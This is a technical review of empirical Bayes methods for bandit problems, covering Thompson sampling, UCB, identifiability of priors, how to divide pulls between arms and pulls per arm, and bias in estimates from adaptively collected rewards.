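# Learning the prior from data in bandit problems: empirical Bayes and adaptive algorithms when the arm distribution is unknown

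## Bandit problems and the role of the prior

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. There are K options, called arms, and n rounds. In each round the algorithm pulls one arm and receives a random reward, whose mean is fixed for that arm. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a running example: the headlines are the arms, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. In a medical trial, the original application, the arms are treatments and the rewards are patients' outcomes.

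Bandit problems are hard because the algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. If a news site always shows the first headline, its editors never learn whether the second is better, but if it keeps testing all of them, it shows many visitors bad ones. Advance knowledge would help a good deal. If the editors knew that nearly all headlines attract clicks from 5 to 15 per cent of visitors, they would conclude little from a new one that got two clicks from its first three visitors. Bayesian algorithms express such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the arms' mean rewards before any pull, and they choose well when the prior is right. In practice, people rarely know the right prior. This raises the question of whether an algorithm can learn the prior from the rewards themselves, and how close its performance then comes to that of an algorithm that had the true prior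 from the start.

### Regret, prior and posterior

Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the largest of these means. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not always pulling the best arm:

R(n) = n·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₙ)],

where aₜ is the arm it pulls in round t. If two headlines have click rates of 0.10 and 0.08, every thousand visitors who see the worse one add 20 clicks to the regret. Some applications care only about a final recommendation. The measure is then simple regret, the gap between μ* and the mean of the one arm that the algorithm recommends at the end.

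One can ask for a guarantee on regret that holds whatever the means are. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins shows that no algorithm can guarantee expected regret of smaller order than √(Kn). Alternatively, one can take the means to be a draw from a prior P and average the regret over P:

BR(n) = E[ E[R(n) | μ] ], with the outer average over μ drawn from P.

Bayes regret is the expected regret averaged over arm means drawn from the prior P. A regret bound that holds for all possible means also bounds the Bayes regret, since an average cannot exceed the worst case. The reverse does not hold, because an algorithm can have low Bayes regret and still do badly on problems that are rare under P. This is a sensible tradeoff as long as P is right.

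As rewards come in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible set of means by the probability of the observed rewards given those means, then rescales the products to sum to one. Slivkins proves that the same history of pulls and rewards gives the same posterior, whichever algorithm produced it. An algorithm picks arms using only the history, so its choice probabilities are the same for every candidate set of means and cancel out of Bayes' rule. If the arms' means are independent under the prior, each arm has its own posterior, which changes only when that arm is pulled.

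In some cases, known as conjugate pairs, the prior and reward distribution combine to give a posterior of the same form as the prior, and the update is simple arithmetic. Two such pairs appear throughout the literature.

**Beta prior, 0–1 rewards.** The Beta(α, β) distribution has a density proportional to μ^(α−1)·(1−μ)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β). A given sequence of s successes and f failures has probability μ^s·(1−μ)^f. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is

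Beta(α + s, β + f), with mean (α + s)/(α + β + s + f).

The numbers α and β therefore act like successes and failures from earlier pulls.

**Gaussian prior, Gaussian rewards.** Let rewards vary around the arm's mean μ with variance σ² (the noise variance), and let μ itself come from a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² (the prior variance). After k pulls with average reward x̄, the logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

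−(μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − k(μ − x̄)²/(2σ²).

This is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is again Gaussian, and completing the square gives

variance = 1/(1/σ₀² + k/σ²),

mean = w·x̄ + (1 − w)·μ₀, where w = kσ₀²/(kσ₀² + σ²).

The data and the prior carry equal weight when k = σ²/σ₀². With σ² = 1 and σ₀² = 0.04, that takes 25 pulls.

The effect of the prior is easiest to see in a small sample. Suppose a new headline has had two showings and one click. Under Beta(1, 1), which spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1, the posterior is Beta(2, 2) and its mean is 0.5. Under Beta(20, 180), which has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, the posterior is Beta(21, 181) and its mean is 21/202, or about 0.104. The two estimates differ almost fivefold, and they converge slowly as data accumulate. After 100 clicks in 200 showings the means are 0.5 and 0.3, and after 1,000 clicks in 2,000 showings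 they are 0.5 and about 0.46.

### Two algorithms: UCB and Thompson sampling

UCB algorithms do without a prior. The initials stand for upper confidence bound, an estimate of an arm's mean plus a margin for uncertainty. The version that Slivkins presents, UCB1, works as follows for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. For each arm, take the average of its rewards so far and add the margin √(2 log n / k), where k is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that arm.
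3. Pull the arm with the highest total, record the reward, and return to step 2.

An arm can rank first because its average reward is high or because it has been pulled few times, and either is a reason to try it. For any fixed number of pulls, the probability that an arm's average reward differs from its true mean by more than the margin is at most 2/n⁴. Slivkins uses this bound to derive an expected regret of order at most √(Kn log n), which is close to the best possible guarantee.

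Such caution leads to a slow start. With n = 1,000, an arm's margin stays above 1, the whole range of possible rewards, until the arm has been pulled 14 times. With 5,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, √(Kn log n) is about 21,500, but regret cannot exceed 10,000, so the guarantee is useless here.

Thompson sampling uses a prior. It dates from 1933, when, as *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recounts, Thompson proposed it for allocating treatments in medical trials. With independent arms, each round has three steps:

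1. For each arm, draw one value at random from the current posterior of its mean.
2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Update that arm's posterior with the reward.

Thompson sampling pulls each arm with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one. An arm with a wide posterior sometimes produces a high draw, so the algorithm pulls it. As the posterior narrows, the algorithm pulls the arm either regularly or hardly at all.

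Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, attribute the method's wide use to its computational efficiency across a broad range of problems. The fully Bayesian solution, which would plan every future pull, is computationally intractable, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Thompson sampling as a common approximation to it. Thompson sampling is a heuristic and need not be optimal even with the true prior, so an algorithm that performs as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior may still fall short of the optimum.

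In the headline example, the choice of prior can change which headline the site shows next. Suppose the site also has an old headline with a known click rate of 0.2. Under Beta(1, 1), after one click in two showings, Thompson sampling draws a click rate above 0.2 for the new headline about 90 per cent of the time, and shows it next whenever it does. Under Beta(20, 180), this happens in fewer than one draw in a thousand. Showing the new headline as often as Beta(1, 1) implies is sensible if the click rates of new headlines range evenly from 0 to 1, but if they cluster around 0.1, visitors will usually see a headline that is probably worse than the old one.

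The theory depends on the prior in a similar way. Slivkins's bound on the Bayes regret of Thompson sampling, also of order √(Kn log n) up to logarithmic factors, relies on the arm pulled and the best arm having the same probability distribution given the history. This holds only if the algorithm's prior is the distribution from which the means were drawn. However, Thompson sampling with independent uniform priors and 0–1 rewards has a guarantee of the same order for every set of means. A flat "fake" prior is therefore safe in the long run, but it forgoes any earlier benefit of using the true prior.

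### Estimating a prior from many similar cases

The statistician Herbert Robbins founded the study of both bandit problems and empirical Bayes. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in their memoir *Herbert Robbins*, date both innovations to 1951–1956, when Robbins was still fairly new to statistics.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, introduced the sequential sampling problem without using a prior. He considered two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, with a dollar for each head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose up to 50 cents per toss relative to the better coin. Keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail cuts the worst long-run loss to about 17 cents per toss. Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss goes to zero. The player tosses the coin with the better average so far, except at a fixed and increasingly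 sparse set of times reserved for each coin.

The other subject began a year earlier with compound decisions, in which a statistician faces many separate problems of the same form and wants to keep the total error low. Robbins found that basing each decision on the data from all the problems can reduce that total, even when the problems are unrelated. For example, one observation could be of a butterfly in Ecuador and the next of an oyster in Maryland. Lai and Siegmund report that many contemporaries thought the idea elegant but useless.

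The step to priors followed in 1956. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, supposed that the same estimation problem recurs, each time with a new parameter from one fixed but unknown prior. The past observations then carry information about that prior. Lai and Siegmund illustrate the idea with drivers. Each driver has a personal accident rate θ, and the number of accidents in a year, x, follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of rare events) with mean θ. Let p(x) be the share of all drivers who have x accidents. The best estimate of θ for a driver with x accidents, in terms of squared error, is

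E[θ | x] = (x + 1)·p(x + 1)/p(x).

This follows because θ times the Poisson probability of x equals (x + 1) times the Poisson probability of x + 1 for every θ, so the equality still holds after averaging over the prior. The estimate depends on the prior only through p, which an insurer can estimate by counting. If 100 drivers had two accidents and 20 had three, the estimate for a driver with two is 3 × 20/100 = 0.6.

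Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior, or whatever feature of it the decision needs, from data on many similar cases, and then apply Bayes' rule as if the estimate were true. Robbins noted that the feasibility of this approach depends on how the observations arise and which priors are under consideration, an issue now known as identifiability. Liang and Panchapakesan (1992), in *On a Monotone Empirical Bayes Test Procedure in Geometric Model*, explain that the usual aim is for the expected loss in each new decision to approach the loss of someone who knew the prior. They add that the practical value of such a result depends on how fast this happens.

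The prior can be learned quickly. Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, simulated 1,500 unknown numbers in two clusters, with one observation of each and a noise variance of 1. Using each observation as the estimate of its number gives an average squared error of 1.0. Knowing the true distribution of the 1,500 numbers, but not which number belongs to which observation, reduces the error to 0.563. Estimating that distribution from the observations gives 0.571, or about 0.64 with only 150 cases, so estimation kept most of the benefit of knowing the prior.

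A bandit algorithm's choices determine what data it collects, whereas each of Efron's cases comes with one observation that nobody chose. Efron also asks which cases should be pooled. Pooling traffic accidents with flood claims may lower the total error over all cases, but it is a poor basis for judging any single claim. Similarly, a news site that estimates its prior from sports headlines and applies it to obituaries may misjudge individual obituary headlines.

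A hierarchical Bayesian model instead places a probability distribution, the hyperprior, on the possible priors, updates it as data arrive, and averages over the priors that remain plausible. Empirical Bayes picks one prior and ignores the uncertainty about it. Suppose a statistician knows the exact means of m arms drawn from a Gaussian prior with known variance σ₀² and unknown centre. Empirical Bayes centres the next arm's prior at the average of the m means, with variance σ₀². The hierarchical model, with a flat hyperprior on the centre, uses the same centre but a variance of σ₀²(1 + 1/m), which is 50 per cent larger when m = 2 and 1 per cent larger when m = 100. Thompson sampling explores more when its posteriors are wider, so this difference affects how much it explores.

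### Three situations in which the prior can be learned

Empirical Bayes needs repeated cases, and a bandit problem can supply them in three ways.

**Many tasks in sequence.** The algorithm faces m tasks one after another. Each task is a complete bandit problem of n rounds, with arm means drawn afresh from the same prior. For example, a news site might post ten new headlines every morning. After a hundred mornings, it has data on a thousand headlines and can start the next day with a fair idea of how click rates vary. This is the closest of the three to Robbins's scheme.

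**Many arms within one problem.** An online shop has 5,000 products and one front-page slot to feature them. It can show each product only a few times, but from all the showings together it can learn a good deal about how click rates vary across the catalogue, provided the rates can reasonably be treated as independent draws from one distribution. The shop has no earlier task to learn from, so it must estimate this distribution, the prior, from the same showings it uses to get clicks.

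In some bandit problems, the supply of arms is effectively unlimited. Someone who has moved to a large city, for example, decides every evening whether to return to the best restaurant so far or try a new one, and there are more restaurants than evenings. The prior in this setting is called the reservoir distribution, and its upper end matters most. If one restaurant in five is superb, the newcomer should keep looking for a while, but if only one in a thousand is, it is better to settle early for something good.

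This report uses the same notation for all three. K is the number of arms, n is the number of rounds in a task, and m is the number of tasks. σ² is the variance of rewards around one arm's mean, and σ₀² is the variance of the means, across arms or across tasks. Slivkins instead writes T for the number of rounds, and Robbins used n for tosses in 1952 and for past cases in 1956. Efron's N, the number of parallel cases, corresponds to m if the cases are tasks and to K if they are the arms of a single problem.

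## Checking that the rewards can determine the prior

Empirical Bayes has two requirements. The arms or tasks must be similar enough to share one prior (exchangeability), and it must be possible to distinguish that prior from the other candidates using the rewards (identifiability). If either condition fails, adding arms cannot fix the problem, and an algorithm can become very confident in a wrong prior.

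### When arms can share a prior

Arms are exchangeable if, before any pull, every reordering of their means is equally likely. The means can differ greatly, as long as there is no reason in advance to expect one arm to be better than another. For example, ten headlines from the same news desk are exchangeable if they are listed in random order, but not if the site's best writer always supplies the first one.

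The usual justification for a shared prior is de Finetti's theorem, which says that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one distribution, which may itself be random. The theorem does not extend to finite sequences, as Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) note in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*. Suppose an editor knows that exactly one of two headlines is good, but not which one. The headlines are exchangeable, but their means are not independent draws from a shared prior, because learning that one is good shows that the other is bad. So with only a few arms, independence is an extra assumption.

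Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, consider a common prior natural for the arms of one experiment, because the order of the arms usually means nothing. Whether different experiments can share a prior depends on the context, and they would not pool ad targeting with drug discovery. A common prior can also fail within A/B tests, which compare a new version of a web page (the treatment) with the existing one (the control). The control is the status quo, so its mean need not come from the same distribution as the means of new versions. A company may also use one control in several tests. They therefore place the prior on the difference between treatment and control, which discards some information about each arm's level. They apply the method to 61 experiments from the fashion retailer ASOS, where a common prior is easier to defend because a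 single business unit ran all the tests.

Changes over time can break exchangeability too. If readers click more during an election campaign, click rates on the previous month's headlines are poor predictors of click rates on headlines during the campaign.

### Identifiability with 0–1 rewards

A prior is identifiable if no other candidate prior gives the same reward distribution. If two priors give the same distribution, even data from infinitely many arms cannot distinguish them.

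With 0–1 rewards, this depends on the number of pulls per arm, k. An arm with mean μ gives s successes in k pulls with a probability proportional to μ^s·(1−μ)^(k−s). Averaging over the prior gives

P(s successes) = C(k, s)·E[μ^s·(1−μ)^(k−s)],

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s pulls out of k. Multiplying out the bracket leaves powers of μ no higher than k, so the distribution of the rewards depends on the prior only through its first k moments, E[μ], E[μ²], …, E[μᵏ]. Any two priors that share these moments are indistinguishable at k pulls per arm.

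If each arm is pulled only once, click-or-no-click rewards can reveal only the mean of the prior. Suppose that under one prior every new headline has a click rate of 1/2, while under another half of them have a rate of 0 and half a rate of 1. Under either prior, half of the first showings lead to a click. Suppose the site also has an old headline with a known click rate of 0.6. Under the first prior, it should never show a new headline, since each showing loses 0.1 clicks on average. Under the second, the first showing of a new headline also loses 0.1 clicks on average, but half of the time it finds a headline that every visitor clicks, which gains 0.4 clicks in every later round. The site should therefore try new headlines until it finds one of these, unless very few rounds remain.

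A second pull of each arm distinguishes the two priors. Under the first prior, half of the arms give one success and one failure, and under the second none do. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use the same reasoning for coins tossed twice. If the four possible outcomes are equally common, almost all the coins must be close to fair, because variation between them would produce more matching pairs. The two pulls must come from the same arm, because single pulls of twice as many arms would again show only the mean.

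Two pulls per arm are not always enough to determine the prior. For example, one prior might give half of the arms a success probability of 0.3 and half 0.7, while another gives 80 per cent of them 0.4 and 20 per cent 0.9. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so two pulls per arm produce the same distribution of rewards under either prior, although the best arms are much better under the second. With three pulls the distributions differ slightly. Exactly two successes occur on 31.5 per cent of arms under the first prior and 27.9 per cent under the second. It would take several hundred arms to detect the difference reliably.

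*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that if a prior allows only r different values, 2r − 1 pulls per arm are enough to distinguish it from every other prior with r or fewer values, while 2r − 2 pulls can be too few. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher trace the result for 0–1 rewards to Teicher in 1963. They also report that 2r pulls per arm distinguish the prior from every other prior with a finite number of values. The fair coins are an example with r = 1. With one pull per arm, "all at 1/2" is the only single-value prior that fits the reward distribution, and with two pulls it is the only prior of any kind that fits.

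### Gaussian rewards and the noise variance

With Gaussian rewards and a known noise variance σ², one pull per arm is enough to identify any prior. A reward is the arm's mean plus independent noise, X = μ + ε. For every real number t, therefore,

E[e^(itX)] = E[e^(itμ)]·e^(−σ²t²/2).

The left-hand side is the characteristic function of the rewards, which determines their distribution. The last factor is known and never zero, so dividing by it gives the characteristic function of the prior, and hence the prior. A Gaussian reward can take any value, and the full shape of its distribution carries information about the prior, whereas a 0–1 reward has only two possible values, so one pull per arm gives only the share of successes.

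If σ² is unknown, one pull per arm is no longer enough to determine the prior. Under a Gaussian prior, single rewards have variance σ₀² + σ², and any split of that total fits them equally well. For example, prior variance 0.25 with noise variance 1 gives the same distribution of single rewards as prior variance 1 with noise variance 0.25. In the first case an arm needs four pulls for its data to match the weight of the prior, while in the second the first pull already has four times the weight of the prior. Pulling the same arm twice separates the two variances, because the two rewards share μ but have independent noise. Their covariance is therefore σ₀², and half the variance of their difference is σ².

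### Assuming a family of priors

An unrestricted prior has infinitely many moments to learn. If the statistician assumes a Beta or Gaussian prior, there are just two numbers to find, and the family supplies the rest. For a Beta(α, β) prior, two pulls per arm are enough. Let M₁ be the overall share of successes and M₂ the share of arms on which both pulls succeed. These estimate E[μ] and E[μ²], and solving the Beta formulas for the parameters gives

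α + β = (M₁ − M₂)/(M₂ − M₁²), α = M₁·(α + β).

With M₁ = 0.5 and M₂ = 0.3, for example, α + β = 4 and the prior is Beta(2, 2).

However, a wrong choice of family cannot be detected from data on two moments alone. In the earlier example, the prior puts 20 per cent of arms at 0.9 and the rest at 0.4. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance puts only about 1.3 per cent of arms at 0.9 or above, so an algorithm that uses it would stop searching for excellent arms too soon. Such errors matter most when the supply of arms is unlimited and regret depends on the upper tail of the prior.

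### More arms or more pulls per arm

Identifiability means that the rewards would determine the prior if the number of arms were unlimited. With a limited budget, the best way to divide the pulls among arms depends on which feature of the prior one wants to estimate.

The natural estimate of the prior mean μ₀ is the average of the arms' average rewards. Each arm's average has variance σ₀² + σ²/k, because it varies both with the arm's true mean and with the noise left after k pulls. For K independent arms, the variance of the estimate is

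(σ₀² + σ²/k)/K.

The term σ²/(kK) is the noise variance divided by the total number of pulls, so it stays the same however a fixed budget is divided among arms. The other term, σ₀²/K, is smallest when every pull goes to a different arm, because that makes K as large as possible.

Estimating the prior variance, by contrast, can favor several pulls per arm. The variance of the observed averages overstates σ₀² because it includes noise, so the estimator subtracts σ²/k. *Determining sequencing depth in a single-cell RNA-seq experiment* (Zhang, Ntranos and Tse, 2020) makes the same correction to measurements of gene activity, where uncorrected data exaggerate the differences between cells. With one pull per arm and σ² much larger than σ₀², the estimate is a small difference between two large quantities. For a Gaussian prior and known σ², its variance is about 2(σ₀² + σ²/k)²/(K − 1). For a fixed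 total number of pulls, this is smallest near k = σ²/σ₀², where an arm's data and the prior carry equal weight.

The following table divides 1,000 pulls in four ways, with σ₀² = 0.25 and σ² = 1.

| Arms | Pulls per arm | Variance of the estimated prior mean | Variance of the estimated prior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00125 | 0.0031 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0035 | 0.0025 |
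| 10 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.015 |

Ten arms are too few for either purpose, however accurately the algorithm estimates each arm's mean reward. The choice between 100 and 1,000 arms makes less difference here, but it can matter a great deal when the arms are very similar. Under the Beta(20, 180) prior for headlines, σ²/σ₀² is 200. With two showings per headline, the estimated prior variance would reach twice its standard error only after about 160,000 headlines. With 200 showings each, about 30 headlines would be enough, and the total number of showings would be roughly a fiftieth as large.

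Published recommendations differ accordingly. Zhang and colleagues find that, for most features of the distribution of a gene's activity across cells, the best design has about one reading per cell, and any extra budget should go to more cells. For one gene in a data set of 4,340 cells, using ten times as many cells with a tenth of the readings each would have halved the error. This agrees with the rule above if the variation between cells is about as large as the noise in a single reading. *Optimal one-way random effects designs for the intraclass correlation* (2005) recommends groups of four when the only constraint is the total number of observations. It aims to estimate the share of total variance that lies between groups, σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²). This requires repeated observations within groups because the noise variance is also unknown.

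### Recovering the whole prior

Without a parametric family, the learner has to recover an entire distribution from a few pulls of each arm. Researchers usually measure the error by the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. If all coins are fair, an estimate that puts every coin's chance of heads at 0.45 has an error of 0.05, and one that splits the coins between 0 and 1 has an error of 0.5.

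The obvious estimate is the histogram of observed success rates. Its error is of order 1/√k however many coins there are, because noise spreads out the rates. Tian and colleagues showed that one can do better:

1. For each j up to k, estimate the j-th moment of the prior. For a coin with X heads, the fraction C(X, j)/C(k, j) is the share of groups of j tosses that were all heads. Its expected value is μʲ, so its average over the coins estimates E[μʲ].
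2. Find a distribution on a fine grid between 0 and 1 whose moments are as close as possible to these estimates.

With enough coins, the error is of order 1/k. The proof uses the fact that a polynomial of degree k can approximate any function of limited slope to within order 1/k, so two priors with the same first k moments must be fairly close. But Tian and colleagues also prove that some pairs of priors with the same first k moments are at least 1/(2k) apart. Even with unlimited coins, then, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4k), which is 0.05 at five tosses per coin.

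The error bound requires a very large number of coins to be useful, because its second term grows like 3ᵏ and shrinks only like 1/√K. At ten tosses per coin, it takes trillions of coins to bring the bound below 1, the largest possible error. In practice the method did well with far fewer. Tian and colleagues applied it to 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records of whether it left late. They closely recovered the distribution of delay rates in the full data from six or ten records per flight. They also used Norwegian records of dog litters to check whether the chance of a puppy being male varies between litters. The estimated first two moments were 0.497 and 0.249, against 0.5 and 0.25 if every puppy has an even chance, and they detected no variation.

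*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) analyses nonparametric maximum likelihood, which chooses, among all distributions, the prior that makes the observed counts most likely. This method also achieves an error of order 1/k when k is at most of order log K. For larger k, up to nearly K^(2/9), the error is of order 1/√(k·log K). No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor, and this one needs no tuning. The best-fitting distribution of counts is unique, but several priors may produce it, so a program may return one of many priors that fit equally well.

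A small Wasserstein error in the estimated prior can still matter to a bandit algorithm. For example, if one arm in a hundred is better than the rest by 0.5 and the estimated prior omits such arms, the error is only 0.005.

Recovery through Gaussian noise is slow for a different reason. One pull per arm identifies the prior, but noise blurs its finer features until very different priors produce almost the same rewards. Dedecker and Michel (2013), in *Minimax rates of convergence for Wasserstein deconvolution with supersmooth errors*, prove that with a fixed noise variance, the best guaranteed error falls only as 1/√(log K). Going from a thousand arms to a million doubles the logarithm and thus cuts the error by less than a third. Durot and Mukherjee (2024), in *Minimax Optimal rates of convergence in the shuffled regression, unlinked regression*, add the effect of the noise level. Averaging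 k pulls reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√k, and their result then gives an error of order

σ/√(k·log K) + 1/√K,

up to logarithmic factors in a narrow range of noise levels. The first term has the same form as the rate for coins. When it dominates, doubling the pulls per arm helps as much as going from a thousand arms to a million.

These are worst-case rates for estimating the whole distribution, and many decisions require knowing less about it. The mean and variance of a prior can be estimated with an error of order 1/√K. In Efron's simulation, 1,500 single observations were enough to capture nearly all the benefit of knowing the prior, because the features that are hard to recover through the noise also have little effect on the best estimate from one noisy observation. After many pulls of an arm, the noise is smaller and finer features of the prior begin to matter, but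 by then the estimate depends mostly on the arm's own data.

### Arms that nobody pulls

The recovery results for coins assume that each coin is tossed the same fixed number of times. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2019) contrasts this with adaptive sampling, in which earlier results determine which coin to toss next. Bandit algorithms sample adaptively, which biases some estimates of the prior, and they may never pull some arms.

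Adusumilli and colleagues show that the likelihood of the data, as a function of the arms' means, is a product with one factor per arm. An arm that is never pulled contributes a constant factor, so it provides no information about the prior. This matters little if all arms share a prior, because the prior can be estimated from the other arms' rewards, but it is a serious problem when each arm has its own prior. Suppose a hospital chooses among the same three treatments for one group of patients after another, and each treatment's effect varies between groups according to that treatment's own prior. If the algorithm starts by assuming that the third treatment works poorly and never tries it, it will learn nothing about that treatment's prior, even after a thousand groups, and will keep its initial assumption.

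The same holds for correlations between arms. If the hospital tries the first treatment in some groups and the second in others, but never both in one group, it can learn how each treatment's effect varies across groups but not whether the two effects tend to be high together. To learn this, it must sometimes give both treatments in the same group, even when one already looks worse.

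## Estimating the prior from rewards that a bandit algorithm collected

The estimators described so far treat the number of pulls per arm as fixed. A bandit algorithm chooses which arm to pull after seeing each reward, so the number of pulls depends on the rewards, and an arm's average reward becomes a biased estimate of its mean. Data on more arms do not remove this bias, because the errors do not cancel out across arms. Maximum likelihood avoids the problem, even when we don't know how the algorithm chose its pulls.

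### Why average rewards are biased

Under most common bandit algorithms, an arm's average reward tends to underestimate its true mean. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* for a class of algorithms that includes Thompson sampling and a UCB algorithm. Their simplest example has two arms with 0–1 rewards and three rounds. The algorithm pulls each arm once, then pulls the arm with the higher reward, or arm 1 if they tie.

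Suppose two arms each succeed with probability 0.5. Each is pulled once, and a third pull goes to the arm with the higher average, or to arm 1 if they tie. If arm 1 starts with a success, it always gets the third pull, and its expected average is 0.75. If it starts with a failure, its expected average is 0.25 when arm 2 also fails and arm 1 gets the third pull, and its average stays at 0 when arm 2 succeeds. Arm 1's expected average is therefore 0.4375 instead of 0.5, and so is arm 2's. Both are too low because an arm that starts well tends to get more pulls, which bring its average back towards the true mean, while an arm that starts badly gets fewer chances to recover.

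Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula. Let x̄ be an arm's average reward and k its number of pulls. The algorithm chooses each pull before it sees the reward, so the expected total reward from the arm is μ·E[k]. This total is also x̄·k, and therefore

Cov(x̄, k) = μ·E[k] − E[x̄]·E[k],

bias = E[x̄] − μ = −Cov(x̄, k)/E[k].

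The average is too low whenever higher rewards lead to more pulls. In the example, the covariance is about 0.109 and the expected number of pulls is 1.75, which gives a bias of −0.0625.

The bias can also be positive. Shin and colleagues point out that Nie and colleagues' result applies to an arm and a time chosen in advance, and that stopping an experiment when the results look good has the opposite effect. If someone tosses a fair coin until the first head, the expected share of heads is about 0.69. Reporting only the arm that looks best at the end also biases its average upward. An A/B test that ends as soon as the new version looks better can therefore overstate its benefit, even though a bandit algorithm running for a fixed time would tend to understate it.

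The bias can fade very slowly. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) find that under UCB1 the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks only as 1/√(log n) for every arm except a unique best arm. For an inferior arm with a noise variance of 1, the leading term is 1/√(2 log n), or 0.27 standard errors after a thousand rounds and 0.19 after a million. More exploration reduces the bias but lowers the reward. In their analysis, doubling the margin in the upper confidence bound roughly halves the standardised bias and quadruples the regret.

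A bias of a fifth of a standard error may not matter much for a single arm. It matters more when estimating the prior from thousands of arms, because averaging over them removes nearly all the random noise but leaves the bias. One could try to correct each arm's average first by giving more weight to rewards from unlikely pulls, but this requires the probability of every pull. Wang and colleagues note that it does not work for deterministic algorithms such as UCB1, which give every arm but one a probability of zero in each round.

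### How the usual estimate of the prior goes wrong

Let arm i have kᵢ pulls and an average reward x̄ᵢ, and write sᵢ² = σ²/kᵢ for the noise variance of that average. The usual estimates are those of the previous section: the average of the x̄ᵢ for the prior mean and, for the prior variance,

variance of the x̄ᵢ − average of the sᵢ².

They rely on x̄ᵢ having mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ² for a given arm. Neither is generally true if the rewards helped determine kᵢ.

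The error can be large even when the averages have no bias. Suppose every arm has a mean of exactly 0, so the true prior variance is 0, and the noise variance is 1. An algorithm pulls each arm once, then pulls it a second time only if the first reward was between −1 and 1. About 32 per cent of the arms get one pull and 68 per cent get two. The variance of the arms' average rewards is 1.02, and the average noise variance is 0.66. The usual estimate of the prior variance subtracts the second figure from the first, which gives 0.36. The estimate is too high because the rule leaves extreme first rewards as they are but averages moderate ones with a second reward.

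### A likelihood that works for any sampling rule

Adusumilli and colleagues show that maximum likelihood avoids this error. The probability of the complete data is a product of two kinds of factors: the probabilities of the algorithm's decisions and the densities of the rewards. As noted earlier, the probabilities of the decisions do not depend on the unknown means. The density of an arm's rewards depends on its mean only through x̄ᵢ and kᵢ. Collecting everything that is free of the means into one factor c gives

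p(data | μ₁, …, μ_K) = c(data) · ∏ φ(x̄ᵢ; μᵢ, sᵢ²),

where φ(x; μ, s²) is the Gaussian density at x with mean μ and variance s². The product is the likelihood that a statistician would use if the numbers of pulls had been fixed in advance.

Adusumilli and colleagues use this result to estimate the prior itself. For a candidate prior G, average the likelihood over independent draws of the means:

p_G(data) = c(data) · ∏ f_G(x̄ᵢ; sᵢ²), with f_G(x; s²) = ∫ φ(x; μ, s²) dG(μ).

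This is the marginal likelihood. Since c does not depend on G, the prior that maximises the product of the f_G terms also maximises the marginal likelihood. One can therefore estimate the prior from each arm's average and number of pulls alone, using standard software written for fixed numbers of pulls.

The product of the f_G terms ranks priors correctly, even though it is not the true density of the data. The factor c cancels in a comparison of two priors, so the ratio of their products is the true likelihood ratio. The expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio of a candidate prior to the true prior is negative unless both give the same distribution of data. Adusumilli and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian rewards, different priors give different distributions of data. With unlimited independent data, the true prior is therefore the only one that maximizes the product.

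Almost any sampling rule is allowed, including one that uses data from other arms or earlier experiments, or one that differs from arm to arm. However, the rule must not use information about the means that is missing from the data. If an editor reads the headlines and shows the ones she thinks are best more often, the number of showings carries information about click rates beyond the recorded clicks, so c depends on the means.

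Ignoring a known sampling rule could lose information only if the rule depended in a known way on the true prior. For example, if somebody else had started a Thompson sampling algorithm with the true prior, the algorithm's choices would contain information about that prior. Adusumilli and colleagues expect any such loss to be negligible in practice.

### The moment equation for a Gaussian prior

Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and unknown variance v. In the working model, which takes the numbers of pulls as fixed, x̄ᵢ has mean 0 and variance v + sᵢ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

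−½ · Σ [ log(v + sᵢ²) + x̄ᵢ²/(v + sᵢ²) ].

Setting its derivative with respect to v to zero gives

Σ (x̄ᵢ² − sᵢ² − v)/(v + sᵢ²)² = 0.

If every arm has the same noise variance s², the denominators are equal and drop out, which leaves

v = (average of x̄ᵢ²) − s².

For example, if the average squared observation is 5 and the noise variance is 1, the estimate of v is 4. This is the usual estimate for a prior whose mean is known to be 0.

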